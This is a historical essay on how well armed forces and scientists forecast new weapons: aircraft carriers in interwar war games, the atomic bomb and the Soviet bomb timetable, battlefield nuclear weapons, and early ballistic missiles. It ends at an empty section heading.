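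The US Navy studied carriers through war games at its War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Officers there moved model ships across a large marked floor. Each side knew only what its own scouts could have seen, and umpires used tables to work out hits and losses. In the early 1920s the players began to include carriers that nobody had yet built. They found that carriers attack in pulses, whereas battleships fire a steady stream of shells. A carrier sends its aircraft out together and then has to wait for them to return, refuel and rearm.

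Aircraft attacking together could overwhelm a fleet's guns. Suppose the guns can shoot down ten aircraft in any one raid. If sixty aircraft attack in six waves of ten, the guns destroy every wave and no bombs fall. If all sixty arrive together, fifty get through. A carrier's striking power therefore depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air at once. The side that found the enemy first had an enormous advantage, because a massed attack could wreck the enemy's flight decks and leave its carriers unable to strike back.

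The Navy's first carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that the Navy meant to be "no more than an experiment", according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. The ship was slow and improved little on British designs. It became valuable after Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at Newport, took charge of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925. He found the *Langley* operating about a dozen aircraft and pressed the crew to launch and land them faster. After each landing, the crew parked the aircraft at the front of the deck, behind a barrier that protected it from the next arrival, instead of lowering it into the hangar. Within a couple of years the ship was operating about forty aircraft.

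From 1923 the fleet also held large exercises, called Fleet Problems, almost every year. The *Langley* was not ready for the first one, so a battleship played the part of a carrier and a single seaplane represented all its aircraft. The umpires ruled that the seaplane had destroyed a spillway on the Panama Canal. In 1929 the Navy repeated the attack with a real carrier. The *Saratoga* left the main fleet, approached by night and launched about seventy aircraft at the canal's locks at dawn. The umpires judged the raid a success, but also ruled that the defenders had found and sunk the *Saratoga* more than once. Both rulings proved sound in the Second World War, when carriers did heavy damage at long range but were easily lost.

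### What the games missed

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, later wrote to the Naval War College in Newport that its war games had anticipated everything in the war except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. He was being courteous, and he overstated how much the games had anticipated.

The games and exercises took place before ships had radar, so officers assumed that defending fighters would seldom take off in time to stop a raid. Many concluded that carriers should stay well apart so that one attack could not catch them all. This served the Americans well at Midway in June 1942. They sailed in two separate groups, while the four Japanese carriers stayed together and American dive bombers set three of them on fire within minutes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* calls such differences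 in doctrine fundamental to the American victory. Luck also mattered, as did codebreaking, which had told Nimitz where to wait. Later in the war, radar allowed fighters to meet a raid far from the fleet, and the Americans found it better to group several carriers and pool their defences.

The games also left out the hardest part of launching a large pulse, getting aircraft from several ships to the same target at the same time. At Midway the torpedo bombers arrived before the dive bombers and mostly without fighter cover. Of the 41 launched from the American carriers, only a handful returned, and none scored a hit. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that historians have found failures of coordination, intelligence and command throughout the carrier battles of 1942, which the Americans often came close to losing.

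The players also did not expect the carrier to replace the battleship. In most of the war games, carriers fought for control of the air so that the battleships could win the decisive gun duel. The Navy estimated fairly well what massed aircraft could do, but underestimated how much of the war aircraft would decide.

### What Britain and Japan chose

The Royal Navy had the world's first carriers and a long lead in 1918. By 1939 its newest design, the *Illustrious* class, had armoured hangars and room for only about 36 aircraft, less than half as many as an American carrier of similar size. According to Naval Gazing (2024), a blog on naval history, aircraft had become so fast that fighters could not take off in time once lookouts had spotted a raid, so the British decided to rely on guns and armour. Radar then made a large group of fighters a carrier's best defence. By 1945 the British were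 operating their carriers as the Americans did, but with too few aircraft aboard.

Historians have usually treated the Royal Navy's development of carriers as a failure. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, van Tol (1997) judged the carrier revolution "rather less successful" in the Royal Navy than in the U.S. Navy. Kuo disagrees in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020), arguing that the technology itself did not determine one correct way to use a carrier. Britain expected to fight in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, as well as the Far East, near its own bases but within range of land-based enemy bombers. American carriers in the open Pacific would be far from both.

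Britain's forecast about aircraft carriers was a good one for European waters, although radar made it out of date within a few years. In November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from the British carrier *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. Two months later German dive bombers hit the ship repeatedly, but she survived. Britain had also planned for the Far East, but in April 1942 the Japanese carriers there were so much stronger that the British fleet had to avoid them.

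Japan concentrated its carriers more than any other country. In April 1941 its navy grouped its large carriers into a single fleet, and that December six of them launched more than 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The navy was also finishing the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built, because its senior admirals still expected gunfire to decide the war. Neither ship ever fought another battleship, and American carrier aircraft sank both. The navy also funded ships before personnel, which limited the number of airmen, and after the losses of 1942 it could not train replacements fast enough.

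### Umpires who could say no

A trial is of little use for forecasting if its conditions largely decide the result. In September 1934 the British army tested a mobile force that combined Hobart's tanks with a brigade of infantry in lorries, close to the mixture it would need eight years later. The general who ran the exercise was worried about the morale of the traditional arms, and he set conditions that made the mobile force's task very difficult. The umpires then ruled against it, and the idea of a mixed force lost support. Poor handling by the force's commanders contributed to the failure, but the exercise still showed much less about mobile forces than it seemed to.

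The Japanese navy rehearsed its Midway operation in a war game aboard the *Yamato* in May 1942. According to the naval airman Mitsuo Fuchida, an umpire ruled that American aircraft had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the nine hits to three and ruled that one of the two carriers was only slightly damaged. The other stayed sunk but returned to play in the next phase. Historians generally accept this story, though they have found errors in Fuchida's accounts of other events. Japan lost both carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, along with two others at Midway a month later.

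American umpires had some bias, and their tables were often guesswork. But the Navy held 21 Fleet Problems between 1923 and 1940 and hundreds of games at Newport, and officers changed sides and criticised the results afterwards, so a single bad ruling could do only limited damage.

### Buying late

Rosen cites carrier aviation as evidence that simulation and officers' promotion prospects matter more than one person's brilliant forecast. In his account, young officers will not stake their careers on a new weapon unless it offers a route to high rank. Congress gave American naval airmen such a route in 1926, when it reserved command of carriers for officers with flying qualifications.

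Rosen argues that when choosing technologies, armed forces should try to manage uncertainty because they cannot predict well enough to remove it. They can keep several lines of research open and build a few prototypes, which are cheap compared with a fleet. They can then test the prototypes and order in quantity only when the tests or a coming war make clear what they need.

The American carrier programme shows the risk of buying an unproven technology in bulk too early. The Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers, of which 69,000 remained after the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. In 1927, before either ship had taken part in a Fleet Problem, the Navy's senior planners proposed to divide the remainder among five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. A reluctant Congress paid for only one, the *Ranger*, which left the Navy able to change its plans. After exercises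 with the two big ships, the Navy decided that small carriers were poor value and put most of the remaining tonnage into the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, at about 20,000 tons each. Both fought at Midway, while the *Ranger*, too small and too slow for the Pacific battles, spent most of the war in the Atlantic.

Waiting for proof is also risky. The U.S. Navy did not order carriers in large numbers until 1940, and the first of the new *Essex* class entered service on the last day of 1942. After a battle that October, the Navy's only large carrier left in the South Pacific was the damaged *Enterprise*. The Navy could survive this shortage because American shipyards completed 17 *Essex*-class carriers before the war ended. Japan had no industry on that scale, and if it had waited for proof, it would have had no time left to build. Rosen's advice therefore suits a rich country with some warning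 of war much better than a poor one with little time to prepare.

The United States also kept buying battleships, completing ten between 1941 and 1944. William McBride's book, reviewed in *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945* (FitzSimonds, 2002), attributes such choices to a culture in which senior officers resisted any technology that threatened the capital ship and their own control. That may well be why the Navy ordered so many, but the battleships also protected it in case the forecast for carriers was wrong, or right only in daylight. In November 1942, off Guadalcanal, the new battleship *Washington* sank the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* by gunfire at night, when carrier aircraft of that period could do little. *Yamato* and *Musashi* gave Japan similar protection, but its navy could not afford both the battleships and enough trained pilots.

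## The atomic bomb, from first estimates to battlefield weapons

Scientists first estimated the power of an atomic bomb before anyone had built anything like one, so they had to start with whether it could work at all. The bomber, the tank and the carrier already existed in at least a crude form when forecasters judged them. Over the twenty years after those first estimates, officials also forecast when a rival would have the bomb and what an army could do with it on a battlefield. Most of them were less accurate on those questions than the scientists had been about the physics.

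### Twenty-five pounds of uranium

A uranium bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, releasing more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, called the critical mass, the reaction grows until the lump explodes. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is chemically almost identical to it, so separating the two is very hard.

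In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, put the critical radius for an atomic bomb at 2.1 centimetres, which implies a critical mass of only about 600 grams (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). They calculated that a 5-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

The British government then asked a group of scientists to examine the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941), as the group was known, started "with more skepticism than belief" but concluded that a bomb was practicable. Its report that July gave figures for almost everything, so it is easy to score. The outcomes for the plant's cost and output come from Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, which compares German prospects with what the Americans actually built:

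| | Forecast, July 1941 | Outcome, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 25 pounds (11 kg) | About 64 kg |
| Explosive force | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons |
| Plant output | About 1 kg a day | About 1.2 kg a day by late 1945 |
| Plant cost | £5 million (about $20 million) | About $1.2 billion |
| Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 |

The committee proposed to fire two halves of the charge together, each smaller than the critical mass. A 25-pound charge therefore implies a critical mass of between 6 and 11 kilograms. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, though a heavy casing that reflects neutrons back inside lowers it considerably. The committee admitted that its estimate of the critical mass was uncertain, but thought the error very unlikely to upset its general conclusions. It was right. The bomb needed nearly six times as much uranium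 as the committee expected, but each kilogram released about 50% more energy than expected, and a single aircraft could still carry the bomb.

The committee's worst forecast was of the cost, which turned out to be about sixty times its estimate. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the committee costed one factory, while the Americans built three at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, each using a different method. But the committee also underestimated the difficulty of its own method, which was to pump a uranium gas through very fine gauzes. It did not think this would be "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering", and it based its costs on gauzes that already existed. The American factory that used this method had 2,892 processing tanks, and problems making the membranes delayed its start until January 1945.

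The date was a year and a half too early, but the committee had allowed about thirty months for the work and warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, formally began in August 1942. Thirty months from then would have been February 1945, only five months before the uranium was ready.

The committee also underestimated nuclear reactors. It thought heavy water, which helps to sustain a slow, controlled reaction, was unlikely to have immediate value in the war. But a reactor also produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, used graphite rather than heavy water and cost about a third as much as Oak Ridge. By the end of 1945 they could supply enough plutonium for a bomb about every ten days.

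American scientists had been slower to take the bomb seriously. In his May 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee*, the physicist Arthur Compton put radioactive material scattered from aircraft first among the military uses of fission and power for ships second. A draft of the British report reached Washington in July. By November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) was advising that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

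Later American forecasts were even more accurate, as one would expect once the factories were being built. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the Secretary of War that a bomb equal to about 10,000 tons of explosive could be demonstrated before 1 August 1945, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*. The first test, on 16 July, released about twice that. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the uranium bomb would yield between 8,000 and 20,000 tons, a range that included the yield at Hiroshima.

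### German caution and an admiral's certainty

Germany had started its own uranium research in 1939. During the winter of 1941–42, as the war in the east became one of attrition, the army's ordnance office asked the scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that bombs were possible in principle but would take a great deal of resources and not come soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale and handed it to a civilian research council. The historian Mark Walker, in PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, calls this a "reasonable conclusion".

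Events support him. The United States generated about three times as much electricity as Germany and was not being bombed, yet its first bomb was ready only after Germany had surrendered. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using close to 1 percent of American electricity, which would have been about 3 percent of Germany's. Popp and colleagues agree that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. They think it might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun a major effort by about mid-1940.

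They think much less of the research behind the army's decision. The army's report of February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive, but its technical chapters describe no work on plutonium and leave out the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a bomb works. Bethe (2000) writes in *The German Uranium Project* that recordings of the captured German scientists show that their leader, Werner Heisenberg, did not know how to calculate the critical mass even in 1945. The army had good reason to doubt that German industry could deliver a bomb in time, but it had no idea how much uranium a bomb needed, so it could not judge how soon a richer enemy might build one. The army's low expectations show in Germany's spending, which was about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

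Admiral William Leahy, the American president's chief of staff, made a much worse forecast despite having access to much better information. In 1945, after Bush had explained the bomb to President Truman, Leahy told Truman, as quoted in Wikipedia's *William D. Leahy*, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." In his memoirs, as quoted on the site Quotewise, Leahy blamed this "original error" on his long experience with explosives in the Navy, where he had once run the Bureau of Ordnance.

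All of that experience was with chemical explosives, which get their energy from rearranging atoms, not from splitting nuclei. It might have justified doubts about the plutonium bomb, in which a shell of ordinary explosive had to squeeze the metal evenly from all sides, with the detonators firing within about a millionth of a second of one another. Popp and colleagues call this the most difficult problem the bomb's designers solved, and the designers were unsure enough to insist on a full test. But Leahy ruled out every kind of atomic bomb, including the simpler uranium design that nobody thought needed a test. According to *As Leahy Saw It*, Neumann's 1950 review of the memoirs, Leahy doubted the weapon's killing power even after the announcement of the attack on Hiroshima. His scepticism did little harm because nobody acted on it.

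### The Soviet timetable

In September 1944 Bush warned that the American and British monopoly on the bomb could not last more than three or four years. In 1945 Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and he was counting on a shortage of uranium. The United States had most of the known high-grade ore, and a joint trust with Britain was buying up supplies elsewhere. Many of the analysts who later followed the Soviet project for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) came from his wartime organisation, and they relied on much the same reasoning. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, gives their successive estimates:

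| Date of estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate over time. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, analysts repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper after the Soviet test had taken place, three days before Truman announced it.

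The analysts based the date of January 1950 on the American timeline. They believed that in June 1947 the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in 31 months, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947. Steury criticises this method because the Soviet Union had the help of spies, German scientists and published information, and knew that a bomb would work. But the interval was almost exactly right. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The analysts' mistake was to count from a date about five months too late, and they made the error larger when they moved the most probable date to 1953.

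They did so mainly because they believed the Soviet Union was short of usable uranium. The best American ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that even this low-grade ore was scarce, and Western governments had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. The analysts did not know that the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

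Analysts had evidence of what the Soviet Union was doing with its uranium. From December 1946, an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers showed three railway wagons of it leaving for a uranium works near Moscow. The analysts worked out that this much calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They rejected the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a project of that size, although that estimate was weaker evidence than the calcium shipments.

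In July 1948 the CIA accepted that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* raised the number of bombs that the Soviet Union might have by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

As late as July 1950, the analysts also believed that Soviet spies had gained nothing from the Manhattan Project. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had confessed to passing on its secrets and gone to prison. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, which is too little to explain an error of four years, let alone Groves's twenty.

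### The Army's atomic division

The US Army bet on the bomb as a battlefield weapon when it was short of money. President Eisenhower took office in 1953 believing that nuclear weapons had made large ground forces mostly obsolete. His "New Look" policy threatened a massive nuclear response to Soviet aggression, which he expected to be a deterrent the country could afford for decades. The Air Force and Navy had the aircraft to carry the bombs. *The U.S. Army Before Vietnam, 1953–1965* (Carter, 2015) reports that the Army shrank from about 1.6 million people in 1952 to just over 860,000 in 1959, although it still had to keep five divisions in Germany and two in Korea. These are close to the conditions in which Kuo expects armed forces to gamble on something radical.

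Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that small nuclear weapons could make up for a shortage of soldiers. AUSA's *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine* explains that he did not know the Army had already studied the question and found that any battle with such weapons would take more troops. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, accepted the proposal anyway and had the Army's main manual rewritten to include the weapons.

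The Army's first nuclear weapon was an 88-ton cannon, which fired an atomic shell in the Nevada desert in May 1953. Rockets and guided missiles followed. The smallest weapon was the Davy Crockett, a launcher that was mounted on a light vehicle or a tripod and fired a warhead with the explosive force of about 20 tons of TNT. Its two versions had ranges of a little over one mile and slightly under three miles.

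Ridgway's successor, Maxwell Taylor, reorganised the infantry to fight with these weapons. His "pentomic" division replaced three regiments with five smaller battle groups and had 13,748 men, down from 18,804. The battle groups would spread out so that none was a target worth an atomic bomb, then come together quickly to attack through gaps that American nuclear weapons had opened in the enemy's line. This required armoured carriers and long-range radios. Taylor also wanted to show that the Army was modern enough to deserve a larger role in Eisenhower's strategy, so his commitment to the new division was only partly a forecast about war.

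The Army was due to finish converting all its infantry and airborne divisions by the middle of 1958, though it had too few carriers and radios. In Germany, each division could carry only one of its five battle groups at a time. A battle group's main weapon was a mortar with a range of about 4,000 metres, too short to cover such widely spread units. An exercise with more than 125,000 soldiers that February showed that commanders would have to take troops out of the fighting to guard the nuclear weapons. The organisers were supposed to make each corps plan for evacuating 2,000 casualties a day, but left this out because it would have taken over the exercise. A later exercise opened with 49 nuclear strikes on NATO bases, after which observers found it hard to make the rest seem real to the participants.

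The Davy Crockett entered service in 1961. It was inaccurate in tests, and its range was so short that the blast and radiation endangered its own crew. Only the president could authorise its use, so a crew might have to wait for a decision from Washington while the enemy was a mile or two away. The Army deployed it in limited numbers and later replaced it with nuclear shells for ordinary howitzers.

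President Kennedy approved a new kind of division in May 1961, with three brigades, more conventional artillery and a mix of tanks and infantry that commanders could adjust. General Paul Freeman said of the earlier pentomic division, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it." Taylor thought the Army could have fixed the pentomic division by reinforcing it, and he had a point about mobility, because a much better armoured carrier was arriving. But carriers would not have restored the division's conventional firepower, and small wars were becoming more likely than a nuclear one.

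The deeper problem with Taylor's plan was that the enemy could use the same weapons. A study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) imagined NATO using battlefield nuclear weapons in 1967 to stop a Soviet attack, and assumed the Soviets would do the same. Both armies would then have to scatter and replace huge losses, so the weapons were no longer a cheap substitute for soldiers. Even so, battlefield nuclear weapons outlasted the pentomic division by almost thirty years. Political leaders began to see them as a liability in the late 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), but NATO ministers did not endorse the withdrawal of the last 1,300 nuclear artillery shells from Europe until October 1991. Supporters could always defend the shells as a deterrent, whether or not they would be useful in a war.

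### Wars that did not happen

Bernard Brodie had made that argument about nuclear weapons in general as early as 1946. In *The Absolute Weapon*, he wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on it would have to be to avert them. He saw no adequate defence against the bomb. He argued that if a country could still strike back after a surprise attack, the attacker would lose its own cities and gain nothing, even if it had many more bombs. He therefore thought that protecting the ability to retaliate mattered most.

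Truman also came to see the bomb as different from other weapons, though not consistently. Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* recounts that in July 1948 he told military leaders who were pressing him for control of the bomb that "this isn't a military weapon". In memoirs published seven years later, he wrote of the decision to bomb Japan, "I regarded the bomb as a military weapon". Leahy was less hopeful than Brodie. According to a 1950 press report, *A-Bombing of Japan Was Needless*, he allowed that terror might restrain countries from using the bomb on each other, but called it practically certain that enemies would some day use it on the United States.

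No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. This supports Brodie's argument far more than it supports anyone who planned on nuclear battles. It does not prove that the bomb kept the peace, because there may have been no attack to deter. The CIA analysts who got the date of the Soviet bomb wrong also said throughout the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Steury considers that judgement accurate, although the American monopoly may explain why an attack was unlikely. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that the memory of two world wars would have been enough to prevent a third.

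Failures of deterrence are easier to see than successes. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, all against opponents that had nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly did. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons do not prevent every kind of attack, but they provide little evidence about Brodie's claim, which concerned war between countries that could destroy each other's cities.

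Even if the bomb did prevent such a war, the peace does not show how many bombs were needed. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, estimated that destroying the Soviet Union would take 232 warheads, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*. Burke wanted to put missiles on submarines, so he had an interest in a figure that a submarine fleet could supply. By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 warheads. The absence of nuclear war does not settle whether Burke's figure was too low or the other 30,000 or so warheads were unnecessary.

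## The long-range ballistic missile, 1942 to 1961

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first few minutes of flight and then coasts in an arc to its target. The first used in combat was the German V-2, which cost far more than its results were worth. Fifteen years later, a missile working on the same principle could carry a hydrogen bomb to another continent in about half an hour. German leaders overestimated the ballistic missile, and leading American scientists and officers then underestimated it. In 1954 an American committee predicted almost exactly when the United States would have an intercontinental missile.

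### A ton of explosive at a time

Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the German army's rocket programme, based the V-2's requirements in 1936 on the gun that had shelled Paris in 1918. He wanted twice the range and about a hundred times the explosive, with an error of only two or three metres for every thousand metres of flight, or less than a kilometre at the V-2's range of about 300 kilometres. In October 1942, after several failures, a test rocket flew well over 100 kilometres, which led the government to order production. In July 1943 Hitler told Albert Speer, his armaments minister, that the rocket could decide the war. Hitler wanted 2,000 a month and a ten-ton warhead.

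The V-2 carried a warhead of about one ton, and German factories never made more than about 700 rockets a month. The first reached Britain on 8 September 1944 and the last on 27 March 1945. *Arithmetic of Stress* gives 1,054 rocket incidents on land in Britain. London was the chief target, but only 518 of the rockets fell in its civil defence region, which covered about 700 square miles. The rockets killed about 2,750 people in Britain, between two and three per rocket. They delivered roughly 1,000 tons in seven months, while British bombers dropped more than four times that on Dortmund in one day in March 1945.

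Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, estimates that the V-2 cost about half a billion dollars, a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. Germany's economy was much smaller, so the V-2 was a burden comparable to the bomb. At least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died building the rocket, probably more people than its attacks killed.

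Air Chief Marshal Roderic Hill commanded Britain's fighter defences, which could not stop a V-2 in flight. In a report that The Gazette published in 1948, he attributed the rocket's poor results to its inaccuracy and to the small scale of the attack, which the Germans divided between London and Antwerp. But he thought a heavier attack would have been easier to counter, because to fire much faster the Germans would have had to store rockets and fuel near the launching sites, giving Allied bombers worthwhile targets.

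### Lord Cherwell's objection

In the spring of 1943, British officials studied photographs of Peenemünde, a German research station on the Baltic coast, that showed large torpedo-shaped objects lying in the open. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the investigators disagreed about what the objects were. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the inquiry, was fairly sure that Germany was developing a long-range rocket. The physicist R.V. Jones kept an open mind. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was certain that such a rocket was impossible.

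Cherwell reasoned that a rocket of this kind would need enormous thrust to take off, and that only an enormous charge of solid fuel could supply it. The rocket would therefore have to be very large and would need a conspicuous launcher, such as a giant gun or ramp, but nobody had found one.

Both sides of the argument wrongly assumed that any rocket would burn solid fuel, according to another article in Weapons and Warfare. Solid fuel burns inside its own case, so the whole case must be strong enough to hold the pressure, which makes a big rocket very heavy. The V-2 instead pumped alcohol and liquid oxygen from light tanks into a small combustion chamber. More than two-thirds of its launch weight was fuel. It needed no ramp, because it took off upright from a small stand that its crew could set up on firm ground.

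By August 1943, Sandys considered a range of 200 miles or more "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel (Sandys, 1943, *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*). That was close to the V-2's actual range, though he still expected the rocket to need firing sites served by railways.

Those who believed in the rocket often exaggerated it, and some British estimates gave it a ten-ton warhead. *Lost In Space*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, describes how such assessments alarmed the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison. Confidence returned too soon as the Allies advanced through northern France. On the evening of 7 September 1944, according to *Lost In Space*, Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over and discounted the predictions of rocket attacks, but the first V-2 landed the next day.

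Cherwell wrongly forecast that such a rocket was not feasible, though he would have been right if he had said only that it would be a poor way to deliver explosives.

### Bush's case against the missile

After the war many American officers wanted to put atomic warheads on rockets like the V-2, because nobody could intercept them. Vannevar Bush disagreed. He had forecast both the first atomic bomb and the end of the American monopoly fairly well, so his doubts carried weight. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years".

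Bush gave fuller reasons in his book *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), which Gainor summarises. He thought that the V-2's range of 200 miles was nearly the limit for a single-stage rocket with chemical fuel. Designers could go further by using several stages or carrying less explosive, but he called the likely cost "astronomical". He also doubted that a rocket could hit a distant target. A V-2 that missed by four miles after flying 200 was off by 2 percent, and the same percentage error over 5,000 miles would be a miss of 100 miles. He wrote that as long as atomic bombs were scarce, "one does not trust them to a highly complex and possibly erratic carrier".

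Bush was partly right. The V-2 had been a waste, and the first American intercontinental missile did not fly until 1957, twelve years after his testimony. But he was too pessimistic about range, partly because he overlooked better fuels. His larger mistake was to judge future rockets by the bomb of 1945, which was heavy, rare and, by later standards, weak. As his own phrase about scarcity showed, his conclusion depended on bombs being scarce, and the American stockpile grew from about 170 in 1949 to more than 1,100 in 1953.

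A better approach was available from the start. In November 1945 the Guided Missiles Committee, a wartime advisory body, proposed that missiles should evolve along with atomic energy, which would serve first as a warhead and later perhaps as a propellant. Nuclear propulsion came to nothing, but the committee had seen that any forecast about missiles depended on how bombs would develop.

### Why the Air Force waited

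In 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force the following year, hired the aircraft company Convair to develop a long-range rocket under the name MX-774. The service cancelled the project in July 1947 because of budget cuts, and Convair used the remaining funds to launch three test rockets in 1948. According to Neufeld's (1990) official Air Force history, the company also spent its own money on lightweight pressurised tanks and on a warhead that separated from the rocket before re-entering the atmosphere.

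The project revived after RAND, a research organisation funded by the Air Force, reported in December 1950 that long-range missiles were feasible. The new missile, later called Atlas, had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles. Half the missiles had to land within 1,500 feet of the target, a distance engineers call the circular error probable (CEP). According to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, Convair's design of July 1951 was 160 feet tall and had five or seven large engines. The Air Force's development command thought the missile could be operational by 1960 and wanted to start at once, but the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, had doubts. In 1953 the two compromised on a plan to put Atlas into service in 1965.

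The political scientist Edmund Beard argued in 1976 that the United States could have had the missile considerably earlier if Air Force officers had been less attached to piloted aircraft. There is good evidence of that attachment. In the early 1950s, headquarters policy treated missiles as just another kind of aircraft. General Earle Partridge, who ran the development command, warned of a coming split between missile enthusiasts and "old fogies" who would stick to proven aircraft.

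Gainor thinks the technical obstacles mattered more. Civilian-led research boards also gave long-range missiles a low priority, well below missiles for shooting down bombers. The Air Force spent heavily on Snark and Navaho, two pilotless winged missiles meant to fly between continents, which is hard to explain if it was acting out of loyalty to pilots. It had backed the wrong kind of missile, as Navaho never entered service and Snark was in service only from 1959 to 1961.

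Gainor's explanation is convincing for the 1940s, when a rocket that met the requirements would have been huge and inaccurate, but less so for 1953. By then the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb and scientific advisers had suggested relaxing the accuracy requirement, yet the Air Force was still planning for a missile in 1965.

### What a lighter bomb changed

The first hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in November 1952, weighed 82 tons and was useless for a missile. But in March 1953 John von Neumann and Edward Teller, two of the scientists closest to the work, told an Air Force meeting that by 1960 they expected a bomb that weighed less than a ton and exploded with the force of a million tons of TNT (one megaton). It would be about fifty times as powerful as the warhead originally planned for Atlas, at a quarter of the weight or less.

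The extra power made accuracy less important. The distance at which blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a warhead 50 times as powerful as the old one of 20,000 tons (20 kilotons) would destroy buildings about 3.7 times as far away.

Suppose that a missile has a CEP of three miles, so half of its shots miss by more than that. If the shots scatter evenly around the target, the chance of one landing within a distance R is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). The results are very different for the two warheads:

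| Warhead | Destroys everything within | Chance of destroying the target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kilotons | 1 mile | 7 percent |
| 1 megaton | 3.7 miles | 65 percent |

In this example, an attacker using the same guidance system would need about 14 missiles with the smaller warhead to match one with the larger.

The lighter warhead also made the rocket easier to build. For a given range, engines and fuel, a rocket's launch weight rises roughly in proportion to its load. If every pound of warhead needs 50 pounds of rocket, cutting the warhead from 8,000 pounds to 2,000 cuts the missile from 400,000 pounds to 100,000, and the thrust needed to lift it also falls by three-quarters. The real saving was smaller, because the guidance equipment and the heat-resistant nose cone did not shrink as much as the bomb. Even so, Atlas entered service with three engines and stood about half as tall as the 1951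 design.

A warhead falling back through the air at many times the speed of sound gets hot enough to burn up. In 1952 Air Force officials learned that a blunt nose would survive this better than a pointed one, because it pushes most of the heat into the surrounding air. A blunt warhead slows down more and may drift further off course, but accuracy mattered less with a megaton bomb.

### The committee's date

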